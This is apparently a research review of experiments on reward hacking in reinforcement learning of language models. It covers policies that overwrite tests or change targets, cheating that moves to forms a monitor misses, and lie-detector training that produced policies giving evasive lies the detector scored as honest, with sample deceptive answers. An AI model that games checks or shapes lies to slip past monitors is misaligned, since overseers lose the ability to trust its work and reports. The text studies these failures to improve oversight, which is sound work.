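Without a monitor, the dropped rule earned the same reward, yet the policy wrote trivial tests in most of its answers. In each run by Khalifa and colleagues, the model also settled on one kind of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the o4-mini solutions, cheated on 96.3% of puzzles after reinforcement learning, always by overriding the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without that fine-tuning, always cheated by changing the target. In one case, it changed the target to 175 because it couldn't reach 57.

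The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why one kind of cheating replaces the others. Suppose 15 of 16 answers use a trivial test and one drops the rule. Without a monitor, all 16 earn a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't reinforce dropping the rule. If a penalty cuts the reward for trivial tests to 0, the answer that drops the rule gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each.

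The dropped rule could grow only because the monitor missed it, but its growth also seems to have depended on the penalty removing a competing behaviour. Similarly, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that in two runs where they blocked the exploit that had won an earlier run, a different exploit took over. A partial monitor can thus make a missed behaviour more common than it would be with no monitor, even while total cheating falls, as it did here, from a majority of answers to about a quarter.

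The comparison included only three unmonitored runs, and two of them collapsed, leaving models that solved far fewer puzzles than before. It also had no full arm with a penalty on every kind of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues did penalise every kind in runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and this held cheating below 20%. Even their largest penalty left a cheat with a quarter of the full reward, more than an honest failure earned. If a full arm on Qwen3-8B had eliminated the dropped rule, the transfer fraction would be 26/1.6, or about 16. A low starting rate would inflate this figure, as in the run by Khursheed and colleagues.

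### Extra pay for the word "indeed"

In a smaller experiment, Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, to answer simple questions about objects. A correct answer earned 1.0. On questions about colour, the answer also earned 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", up to 0.3. The monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed", and the penalty was 10. The table treats four possible answers as one GRPO group, although the real groups had 32 answers.

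| Answer | Reward | Flagged? | Advantage without penalty | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | +0.42 | 1.0 | +0.99 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | +0.65 | 1.1 | +1.01 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | +0.65 | −8.9 | −0.90 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | −1.72 | −9.9 | −1.09 |

At first the penalty dominates, and "indeed" has almost no advantage over the plain answer. Once the flagged words are gone, the 0.1 bonus for "indeed" determines the whole update. In a group of two plain answers and two with "indeed", the rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, so the advantages are −1 for the plain answers and +1 for the others. The trained policy used "indeed" consistently.

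Without the penalty, the policy often used both "indeed" and "actually". An answer can collect both bonuses, so the two words don't compete as the puzzle cheats do. Here the undetected behaviour would have grown even without the penalty, and the monitor didn't remove it because it couldn't detect it.

### Five more toy environments

Ward and colleagues built five other environments of this kind. These rewarded cheating on only half of the prompts, which differed from the rest in a way the model could learn. In the questions about cities, for example, extra words earned a bonus only for cities in the Americas. The table includes the object-colour environment for comparison.

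| Task | Rewarded cheat | Largest bonus | Form the monitor missed | Cheating at the start | Missed form at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it more often | 1.0 | Other words between the repeats | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Add two numbers | The four extra words | 0.3 | No "indeed" | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| Sort a list | Copying it unsorted | About 0.7 to 1.0 | Commas or other text between the numbers | 4.7% | 3.3% |
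| Answer questions about objects | The four extra words | 0.3 | Only "indeed" | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Name a city's country | The four extra words | 0.3 | No "indeed" | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Answer in a given persona | Flattering words | 0.9 | No "beautiful" | 3.0% | 2.0% |

With the penalty, the policies still cheated, but almost only in forms that the monitor missed. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them had much the same result. Cheating therefore moves to undetected forms even without a penalty, as long as training stops reinforcing the detected one. Even when half of the training answers came from prompts where cheating couldn't increase the reward, the penalty failed to eliminate cheating in five of the six environments.

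These results don't show how often a penalty would fail in practice, because the researchers tuned the cheats and monitors until unmonitored training favoured the detected kind of cheating and a penalty failed to suppress the undetected kind.

### A monitor that leaves the reward unchanged

Ward and colleagues mainly wanted to test a different use for the monitor, called gradient routing. They added two sets of new neurons to the model and trained only those. Unflagged answers updated both sets, while flagged answers updated only one, which they deleted after training. Cheats kept their full reward whether or not the monitor flagged them.

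On the puzzles, the share of answers with trivial tests rose as high as 38% during training, but the undetected kinds of cheating did not appear. After the deletion, the model cheated in 1.6% of answers, averaged over eight runs. It solved 79.2% of puzzles in a version where cheating was impossible, up from 60.2% before reinforcement learning. As a control, the researchers let every answer update both sets and then deleted one. That model still cheated in about 22% of answers, so the deletion alone does not explain the low rate of cheating.

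This strengthens the case that removing a competing kind of cheating caused the displacement. The monitor missed the same kinds of cheating as before, and they earned the same reward, but they stayed rare while trivial tests still earned reward. Ward and colleagues give a similar explanation, that an undetected cheat has a smaller advantage when the policy is already cheating in a detected way.

The routing may also have directly weakened learning from undetected cheats, since it changes which weights learn what. Competition can't explain every result, because in some toy environments the undetected forms appeared throughout training and disappeared only with the deletion. The method also has limits. When the researchers swapped the words that the monitor caught and missed in the addition environment, the final model cheated about 60% of the time. The monitor now missed "indeed", which had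 appeared in about 12% of answers at the start, while only about 3% used just the other words. Perhaps the detected words were too rare to displace it.

### Errors with a pattern and errors without one

A model can also learn to cheat despite a penalty when nobody has designed the blind spot or taught it to cheat. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which it could overwrite the function that runs the tests, with ten runs per condition. When a language-model judge penalised suspected cheating, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. With the judge, 29% of cheating answers had an explanation after the code and 21% printed labelled test cases, compared with 5% for each in unmonitored runs. The judge was less accurate on cheats with these features, but the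 correlations were tiny, at about −0.03, so the features explain only a little of its failure.

The researchers also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping correct verdicts. Monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate suppressed cheating at least as well as realistic monitors of similar or higher accuracy. When errors are random, no kind of cheating reliably escapes detection, so the policy gains nothing by switching from one kind to another. With the 90% accurate monitor, cheating earned about 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. This comparison concerns the pattern of errors, and measuring the effect of the detection rate would require experiments that vary it.

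Unlike in the puzzles, heavier penalties suppressed cheating more in these runs, although with one kind of monitor they also led some runs to produce only wrong answers. Penalty size probably mattered here because these monitors still caught some cheats of the kind the policy was using, so a heavier penalty could outweigh the reward from cheating that way. In the puzzles, the monitor never flagged the dropped rule.

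### Moving from cheating to harmful requests

None of these experiments used harmful requests. One limit on applying the results to such requests is that, in the puzzles, the model chooses how to cheat and can switch when one method stops earning reward. With an attack style such as cipher, the user chooses the wording of the request, and the policy can't turn a plain request into an encoded one to avoid a penalty. It can still change the form of its answer, as the policies trained against WildGuard may have done when they opened with a refusal and then helped. This kind of switching is therefore a greater risk when the scorer's blind spot concerns a style of answer than when it concerns a style of request.

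The other is that the puzzles were built so that cheating raises the reward. A safety judge, by contrast, usually gives full marks for refusing a harmful request, so an undetected form of harmful help could score higher than a refusal only if the blind spot is permissive or inverted.

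## Lie detectors with different miss rates

The monitor in the puzzle experiments flagged one kind of cheating and never flagged another. Many scorers fall in between and catch only some cases of a harm. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help decide which answers a reward model should prefer, and varied the share of lies the detector caught from run to run. Lies it missed earned more reward than the truth, so this is an inverted blind spot of adjustable size.

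### From a detector to a reward

Cundy and Gleave used several language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 example conversations. In each one, an AI assistant's instructions contain several facts, a user asks about one of them, and the dataset supplies a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one conversation, the instructions include the fact that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive answer is that nothing has. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the facts in the instructions.

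The detector uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that an answer is a lie from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It reads the middle layer's activations at the end of the answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the dataset, and it was very accurate on the rest, with an AUROC of 0.993. Lowering its threshold raises the detection rate, the share of lies it flags, but also raises the share of truthful answers it flags. Catching over 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

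The detector then helped to label the preference pairs. The design imagines a cheap labeller who prefers lies to the truth, and an expert who reviews whatever the detector flags. A missed lie is worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a caught lie −1. False alarms cost the expert's time but don't change these values, since the expert recognises a truthful answer. No people labelled the pairs. Instead, a formula gave the probability that the lie would be marked as the better answer:

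$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

For a missed lie this is e²/(e² + e), or 73%, as the paper reports. For a caught lie it is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e), or about 12%, but the paper reports 5%. This is probably a slip in the text, because the formula gives 5% for a reward difference of 3, which is the difference between a missed lie and a caught one. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, uses the same rewards and gives 12%.

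Cundy and Gleave trained policies on these pairs with GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO). For GRPO, they first trained a reward model on the pairs, then used it to score eight answers the policy sampled for each prompt. DPO needs no reward model, so they trained the policy directly to make the preferred answer in each fixed pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Both methods started from a model fine-tuned on the preferred answers. They did not use the detector after labelling the pairs, so a policy could learn about the detector's misses only through the preferences.

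### The break-even detection rate

Suppose the detector caught lies at random, with probability t. A lie would then earn 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average. The truth earns 1, so lying would earn more only if t were below one third. The truth's advantage, 3t − 1, plays much the same role as the measure J from Rad and colleagues, because its sign determines whether training favours truth or lies.

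The reward model learns from preferences rather than directly from these values, which shifts the break-even point slightly. If detection were random, the lie would win in a fraction 0.73 − 0.61t of the pairs, which is more than half when t is below about 0.38. On either calculation, a detector that catches most lies should make the policy honest unless the policy finds lies that the detector catches less often than average.

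The table compares this benchmark with three trained policies. Cundy and Gleave tested each on 100 prompts.

| Training | Detection rate | Average reward for lying if detection were random | Pairs in which the lie is preferred | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |

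With the 57% detector, lying would have earned much less than telling the truth if the detector had caught lies at random, yet the GRPO policy lied almost all the time. Nearly all its answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above typical truthful answers. The policy had apparently lowered the scores of its lies little more than it needed to pass. A stricter threshold could have caught many of them, but it would also have flagged more truthful answers.

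In one test prompt, a virtual museum's assistant knows that an exhibit about a company's environmental record is fabricated, and a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts. In the dataset's lie, the assistant says that outside auditors have, and the detector gives this answer a probability above 0.9999 of being a lie. A GRPO policy answered that the goals were part of the company's "verified corporate strategies" and needed no independent verification, and the detector gave that answer a probability of 0.0006. The detector seems to rely partly on wording. Cundy and Gleave wrote a plain lie full of words common in truthful answers, such as "unfortunately", and it scored only 0.07.

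If we treat the 95% detector as the full arm and the 57% detector as the gap arm, the transfer fraction is (93 − 8)/(22 − 8), or about 6. This is far above 1, as with other scorers that reward the missed behaviour.

Cundy and Gleave did not train a policy with random detection. They calculated how random expert checks would affect the average reward, but only to compare labelling costs. Training a policy with random checks at the same rate would have shown directly how much of the lying depended on a pattern in the detector's misses.

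### A jump between mostly honest and mostly deceptive

Deception rose abruptly rather than in proportion to the miss rate. GRPO policies were mostly honest at high detection rates, then lied in more than 85% of answers once detection fell far enough. The paper places this jump at various detection rates between about 60% and 75%, all well above the one-third benchmark.

Even a detector that catches 95% of lies misses some that earn a reward of 2, so an ideal learner would still find them. But the reward model has to learn which lies those are, and a high detection rate leaves it few examples. About 25,000 of the 58,500 preference pairs contain a missed lie at a detection rate of 57%, compared with about 2,900 at 95%.

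Cundy and Gleave tested a stronger reward model by training it on the exact reward values instead of the noisier preferences. Policies trained with it stayed deceptive until the lie detector caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. A better reward model can therefore make a blind spot more harmful, because it reproduces the labelling errors more accurately.

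The number of examples may not explain the whole jump in lying. The stronger reward model identified about 35% of missed lies as missed when the detection rate was 88%, and about 55% when it was 70%. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the policies' share of lies rose from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest change in the reward model alone could account for this increase. GRPO's repeated updates may amplify the effect of that change, since each successful lie makes similar lies more common in the next batch.

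### Why DPO stayed mostly honest

DPO policies lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates, and the share rose gradually as detection fell. This is roughly what would happen if a policy lied as often as the labels favoured lies. At 82% detection, such a policy would lie 23% of the time, while the DPO policy lied 15% of the time. Using the misprinted 5% would lower the predicted rate to 17%, making the match look closer than it is.

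GRPO can depart from that average. Suppose a group of eight answers contains five truthful answers, two caught lies and one missed lie, and the reward model exactly reproduces their respective values of 1, −1 and 2. The advantages are +0.38 for each truthful answer, −1.64 for each caught lie and +1.39 for the missed lie. Training discourages most lying at first, but once the caught lies are gone, it strongly reinforces the rare missed lie, as it does a rare harmful answer under an inverted safety scorer.

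DPO never scores new lies from the policy. Its training data has one lie and one truthful answer for each question, so it is hard to tell whether a lie was preferred because of its wording, its subject or randomness in the labels. When the detector misses more lies, the labels favour lies more often, and DPO can learn this without learning how to write a lie that the detector would miss.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference mainly to GRPO's greater exploration. The comparison doesn't isolate exploration, though, because GRPO also used a separate reward model and a small bonus for varied output. A useful intermediate run would have sampled answers from the policy once, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on those fixed pairs.

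### The KL penalty as a brake

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector missed many lies. At a detection rate of about 68%, policies trained with a penalty weight below 0.05 gave undetected lies in about 90% of their answers. Deception fell as the weight rose, and a strong enough penalty produced honest policies. At about 91% detection, changing the weight had much less effect. Changing the weight made no significant difference to DPO.

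Weak penalties also made the lies more uniform. At a weight of 0.001, every answer followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". At the default weight of 0.1, the answers were much more varied and fluent. Similarly, when Yue and Vance removed the penalty, one of their policies repeated a single invented sentence.

The KL penalty limits how much training raises the odds of a missed lie. If a missed lie earns one point more than the truth and the penalty has weight β, a standard result is that the best policy's odds of giving a missed lie rather than a truthful answer are e^(1/β) times the reference model's. That multiplier is about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

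If the reference model lies 22% of the time, like the untrained model, and the detector misses 32% of those lies, then missed lies make up 7% of its answers and truthful ones 78%. With β = 0.5, the best policy would lie in about 40% of answers. With β = 0.1, it would lie almost always, even if the detector missed only 5% of lies. But the trained policy was honest at β = 0.1 with a 5% miss rate, so the penalty can't be the main reason for honesty at high detection rates. Cundy and Gleave likewise conclude that the reward model had not learned from the few missed lies.

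This suggests that the penalty is an unreliable safeguard at weights as low as the one in *DeepSeek-R1*. However, Cundy and Gleave calculate the penalty over whole answers, so weights from different experiments aren't strictly comparable. The penalty also helps only if the reference model is honest.

### Model size and a replication

Cundy and Gleave repeated the GRPO runs on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All three became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. At intermediate detection rates, the results varied too much to show an effect of model size.

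Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the tests to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. Some of them also worked on the original study, so the replication is not independent. They used CISPO, a variant of GRPO, and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy drifted about equally far from its reference model.

The main result held. Policies became more deceptive as detection rates fell, and were mostly honest when detection was high. At 99% detection, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The decline with size was robust for Llama when detection was at least 80%, and for Qwen at 90% and 99%.

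The decline seems to come from larger models' more honest reference models, which outweighed their more exploitable reward models. It doesn't show that larger models are worse at exploiting a blind spot. Before any of this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, partly because they invented facts, and the largest did so less than 20% of the time. At detection rates of 80% or lower, larger reward models favoured missed lies more strongly. In a regression across runs, a policy's undetected lying rose with both its reward model's preference for missed lies and its reference model's undetected lying, and the two effects were usually similar in size. The regression is correlational, however, and other effects of model size could contribute.

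Deception also rose less steeply in the replication as the detection rate fell. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the most likely causes were the change in KL control and the shorter training of the reward model (two passes through the data instead of four). But when they repeated their Llama runs with a fixed penalty weight, the results were very close to those of the main runs, which makes KL control the less likely cause of the two.

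The replication also found a problem in how the original experiments counted lies. Both teams used GPT-4o to judge the final answers, but Hollinsworth and colleagues gave it stricter instructions that covered omissions and evasions. For one policy trained at 70% detection, GPT-4o found lies in 57.5% of answers with the original instructions and 74.0% with the new ones. A person who reviewed the 33 disagreements without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter verdict in 28 of them. For the untrained model, the gap was smaller, at 23.5% and 30.0%. The policy had learned to lie in ways that both the lie detector and GPT-4o with the original instructions tended to miss, so the original figures probably understate how much deception training added.

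### The detector's rate on the model's own lies

The detection rates in these experiments are for lies in the dataset, and the policy's own lies can be much harder to catch. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected deceptive answers from two Llama models. The models had been instructed to deceive in most cases, but some lies were spontaneous. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter model. Many of the spontaneous lies were subtle, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did.

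This weakens the comparison with random detection. If a policy's natural lies already resemble those the detector misses, it could end up lying often without learning to evade the detector. Two results suggest that training did change how the GRPO policies lied. The 57% policy's answers had detector scores unlike those of either the truthful or the deceptive answers in the dataset, and the template used at low penalty weights is very unlikely to have been the model's usual way of lying. But nobody measured how often the detector caught each policy's lies at the start of training, so the size of the change is unknown.

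A detector can also perform poorly when its training data come from another source. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen.

In the main design, such false alarms only create work for experts. Both teams also tried a version that avoids this work by giving every flagged answer −1, truthful or not. Cundy and Gleave saw one policy lie much more at a 95% detection rate and suspected that it had learned something about the detector from the false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce this increase, even when their detector wrongly flagged about half of truthful answers.

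### A harm category that is only partly covered

Suppose a safety judge catches 60% of harmful answers about fraud. The lie experiments suggest that this rate alone doesn't determine whether the policy learns to refuse. If the missed answers share a style the policy can adopt, the policy may shift towards it, much as cheating shifted to undetected forms in the puzzles. The damage could then stay small over a range of detection rates and rise sharply once the reward model has been trained on enough misses to learn the pattern.

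The reward values matter as much as the detection rate. In general, if the judge catches bad answers at random, they pay off on average only when the detection rate is below

$$t^* = \frac{R_{\text{missed}} - R_{\text{good}}}{R_{\text{missed}} - R_{\text{caught}}}$$

The table applies this to the lie experiments and two safety scorers. The scorer with a helpfulness term uses the values from the earlier permissive example.

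| Scorer | Missed bad answer | Caught bad answer | Good answer | Break-even detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie experiments | 2 | −1 | 1 | 33% |
| Safety score only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Safety score plus helpfulness | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 60% |

If the reward is only a safety score, a harmful answer that the judge misses scores the same as a refusal, as in a silent blind spot. This is the main reason not to apply the 93% figure to an ordinary safety judge. If the reward also includes a helpfulness term, harmful answers could score higher on average than refusals at detection rates up to 60%, even if the misses had no pattern. That is a worse starting point than in the lie experiments.

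The effect of a blind spot also depends on whether the policy controls what triggers it. The policies in the lie experiments could choose how to word their lies, but a policy can't choose what its users request. If a judge misses fraud only when the request is in a certain language or concerns a certain product, the policy could learn to help with fraud whenever such a request appears, but how often users made such requests would limit the harm.

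The detection rate at which policies became honest is unlikely to carry over to other tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that errors a policy can learn to trigger sometimes cause collapse even when the initial error rate is low. To find the threshold for fraud, an experimenter would have to train policies at several levels of coverage, with a random-miss control at each.

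## Which of a judge's flaws a policy finds

A blind spot can reach a policy only through answers that the policy writes during training. Cundy and Gleave's model lied in 22% of its answers before they trained it, so training could reward many lies that the judge missed. Other judges have obvious flaws that the policy never finds.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found such a case in maths training, where judges compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. In tests, a small DeepSeek model used as a judge accepted bare symbols about 24% of the time and random text about 21%, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model to verify answers, which raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. After about 450 training iterations against this more accurate judge, the policy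 learned to submit single symbols or gibberish, and its real accuracy collapsed. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues give a simpler account. A policy can learn to use a flaw only if it sometimes writes the right kind of answer and the judge then accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get a flaw's exposure, the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per training step:

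$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of answers per step, p̂ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of such answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

Their runs used 256 answers per step. If 1% of the policy's answers show a pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.6, or about 1.5 rewarded answers per step. If 2% show a pattern and the judge accepts 61% of those, the exposure is about 3.1. In the main runs, no policy exploited a pattern whose exposure was below 1.92, so the first pattern would probably have stayed rare, while the second could have spread to most of the policy's answers.

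### Fourteen patterns at three doses

The patterns were 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone symbol, an unsupported claim to be correct, or text made to look like a system message. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote them unprompted. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers to the candidate problems fit any of them. Even a judge that accepted every such answer would have rewarded an average of fewer than 0.03 of them per step.

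Lyu and colleagues therefore used fine-tuning to make the policy produce the patterns more often. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with examples of the patterns, and trained the policy on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these percentages rotated across three seeds so that every pattern had each percentage once. A judge's error rate on a pattern stayed the same, so the rotation separates the effect of the policy's habits from that of the judge's flaws. Before each run, the researchers measured how often the judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems and how often the fine-tuned policy produced it in 4,000 samples.

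The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three controls without seeded patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps with no KL penalty, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers that showed it and passed the judge had risen, as a share of all test answers, by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure ranked the first exploited pattern highest. The AUROC column shows how well each measure separated exploited patterns from the others in the 24 runs on the four main judges.

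| Measure taken before training | First exploited pattern ranked highest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's error rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The judge's error rate separates the two groups nearly as well as exposure does, since most patterns are ones the judge rarely accepts. Exposure is more useful for choosing among a judge's serious flaws. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy wrote most often.

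A policy doesn't exploit a pattern if the judge almost never accepts it or the policy has not learned to write it. One judge accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it, although the policies had learned to write all 14. The three control runs paired the most vulnerable judge with a policy that had not learned the patterns, and that policy didn't exploit the judge either.

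Exposure also fits the case that puzzled Huang and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge. Policies with the same starting weights exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, but the original in only one.

The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. Seeding all 14 patterns also replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than would occur by accident. Six further runs addressed both problems. Each started from its own fine-tuned policy with two seeded patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure predicted the policy would find one pattern, while one of exposure's two factors predicted it would find the other. The table gives the first run for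 each pair.

| First exploited pattern | Policy's rate × judge's error rate | Exposure | Other pattern | Policy's rate × judge's error rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% × 0.61 | 3.3 | Claim of a proof | 0.6% × 0.90 | 1.4 |
| Lone symbol | 2.5% × 0.69 | 4.3 | Opening phrase with no work | 0.7% × 0.86 | 1.5 |
| Claim of a proof | 1.4% × 0.90 | 3.2 | Fake system message | 1.9% × 0.30 | 1.4 |

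The pattern with the higher exposure became dominant in all six runs. Predictions based only on the judge's error rate would have been wrong in the first two rows, and predictions based only on the policy's rate would have been wrong in the third.

### How soon exploitation begins

Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation begins. Across the 12 main runs with exploitation, doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps. With t as the step and x as the exposure, the fitted line is

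$$\ln t = 5.64 - 1.03 \ln x$$

An exposure of 3.1 puts the start of exploitation at step 87, while an exposure of 0.1 puts it at about step 3,000, ten times the length of these runs. The policies had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers showing the pattern before exploitation began. This suggests that learning a flaw takes a few hundred rewards and that exposure measures how fast those rewards accumulate.

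The line overpredicts exploitation of rare patterns because it is based only on runs in which exploitation occurred. At an exposure of 1.5, it predicts that exploitation will begin at about step 180, but no policy in the main runs exploited a pattern that rare. In the six runs with two seeded patterns, exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, which was within the range the researchers had recorded beforehand.

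*SimHack* (2026) reports that, when the rest of the training differs, a policy that cheats more often before training can take much longer to start cheating most of the time. Even with the same starting policy, the timing changed with the order of the training problems, the number of answers sampled and the learning rate. Lyu and colleagues kept nearly all of these settings fixed, so their figure of 1.92 applies only to their own training set-up.

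The frequency of cheating in the fine-tuning data alone doesn't determine whether a policy will cheat either. Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples among 2,000 puzzle solutions, then trained three small models with reinforcement learning. Cheating generally began earlier at 10% or 20% than at 5%. In Llama-3.2-3B it reached about 80% of answers at every share, while in Qwen2.5-3B it reached only about 19% at the lowest share. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the larger set with 1.2% cheating, almost never cheated afterwards.

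### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Every case of exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven of these pairs, the policy exploited the judge only in the run with hard problems, and no pair showed exploitation only in the run with easy problems.

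The GRPO advantage explains much of this. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer gets

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is the usual advantage for a reward of 0 or 1, but about 6% smaller because the training software uses the sample standard deviation. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted empty answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem, where it was often the only accepted answer in its group, and 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one.

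Rejections make the difference larger. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average advantage is roughly (f − q)/√(q(1 − q)), which is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than the policy's other answers. If f is 0.61, the average advantage is about +0.98 on hard problems with q = 0.21 and about −0.06 on easy problems with q = 0.64, so training slightly discourages the pattern on the easy problems. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by the policy's rate, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly because the new score ranked the harmless patterns on easy problems lower.

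The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two datasets, so difficulty may not fully explain the gap in acceptance rates. But the gap remained among problems from just one of the datasets.

Harmful requests are like easy problems in that a policy can nearly always get a good safety score by refusing. Exposure would therefore overstate the risk from a silent blind spot, where a harmful answer the judge misses scores no higher than a refusal. Under a permissive blind spot, a rare harmful answer gets a large advantage, like a lone success on a hard problem.

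### Closing one flaw by rule

In four runs, Lyu and colleagues closed a gap in the judge's scoring instead of planting one. Each run repeated an earlier one with the same judge, seed and fine-tuning recipe, but added a rule that rejected one of the patterns the judge would have accepted. Each pair of runs therefore compares the same judge with and without a given flaw.

In two of the runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The policy exploited a different pattern, the same one as before. An audit of the judge alone would have listed the blocked pattern as the judge's worst flaw.

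In the other two runs, where blocking the original winner let another pattern take over, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. In one run, the new winner had the next-highest exposure. In the other, it ranked only third by exposure. Writing the expected winner earned the policy almost no advantage there, because the judge accepted that pattern 30% of the time and the policy's answers in general 26% of the time. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three of the four runs, while the judge's error rate alone predicted it in none.

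In the full arm of a harm-category experiment, the scorer covers the chosen region but may still have other flaws. A policy that can't exploit the region may exploit one of those instead, much as the policies of Ward and colleagues moved to kinds of cheating that their monitor missed. If the policies in both arms exploit the same other flaw, the comparison can look like evidence that the planted gap is harmless.

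### When a second flaw takes over

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it predicts which flaw the policy exploits first, but not always which it exploits last. In the first two rows of the table of paired patterns, the judge accepted the pattern that lost at first more often than the winner. In three of the four runs with those pairs, that pattern later replaced the winner, although its exposure had been only 0.89 to 1.46.

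The average advantage explains the switch. Once lone symbols fill most of each group, the judge accepts about 69% of all answers, and lone symbols no longer score better than average. An opening phrase that the judge accepts 86% of the time still has an average advantage of about +0.37. The switch can happen only if the policy still writes the second pattern occasionally. In the fourth run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had disappeared from the policy's answers by then, and the first pattern to dominate remained dominant.

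Early in training, a policy may exploit the flaw it encounters most often, then later settle on the one that most reliably earns the judge's approval. An experiment that stops soon after exploitation first appears could therefore underestimate the effect of a flaw that the policy rarely encounters at first.

### A bonus added to a clean judge

The seeded patterns were empty answers that only a poor judge would accept. Flaws in a safety judge may be harder to separate from good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind by adding a known bias to a judge that otherwise scored answers on quality:

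$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha \, b$$

The clean score J runs from 0 to 1 and comes from Qwen3.5-27B, which grades each answer against a written list of criteria. A second copy of the same model checks for one chosen feature and sets b to 1 if present and 0 if not. In the main runs, α was 0.5, so an answer could gain half of the maximum clean score just by having the feature. Because J and b are separate, the researchers could see when the policy began to raise its reward without writing better answers.

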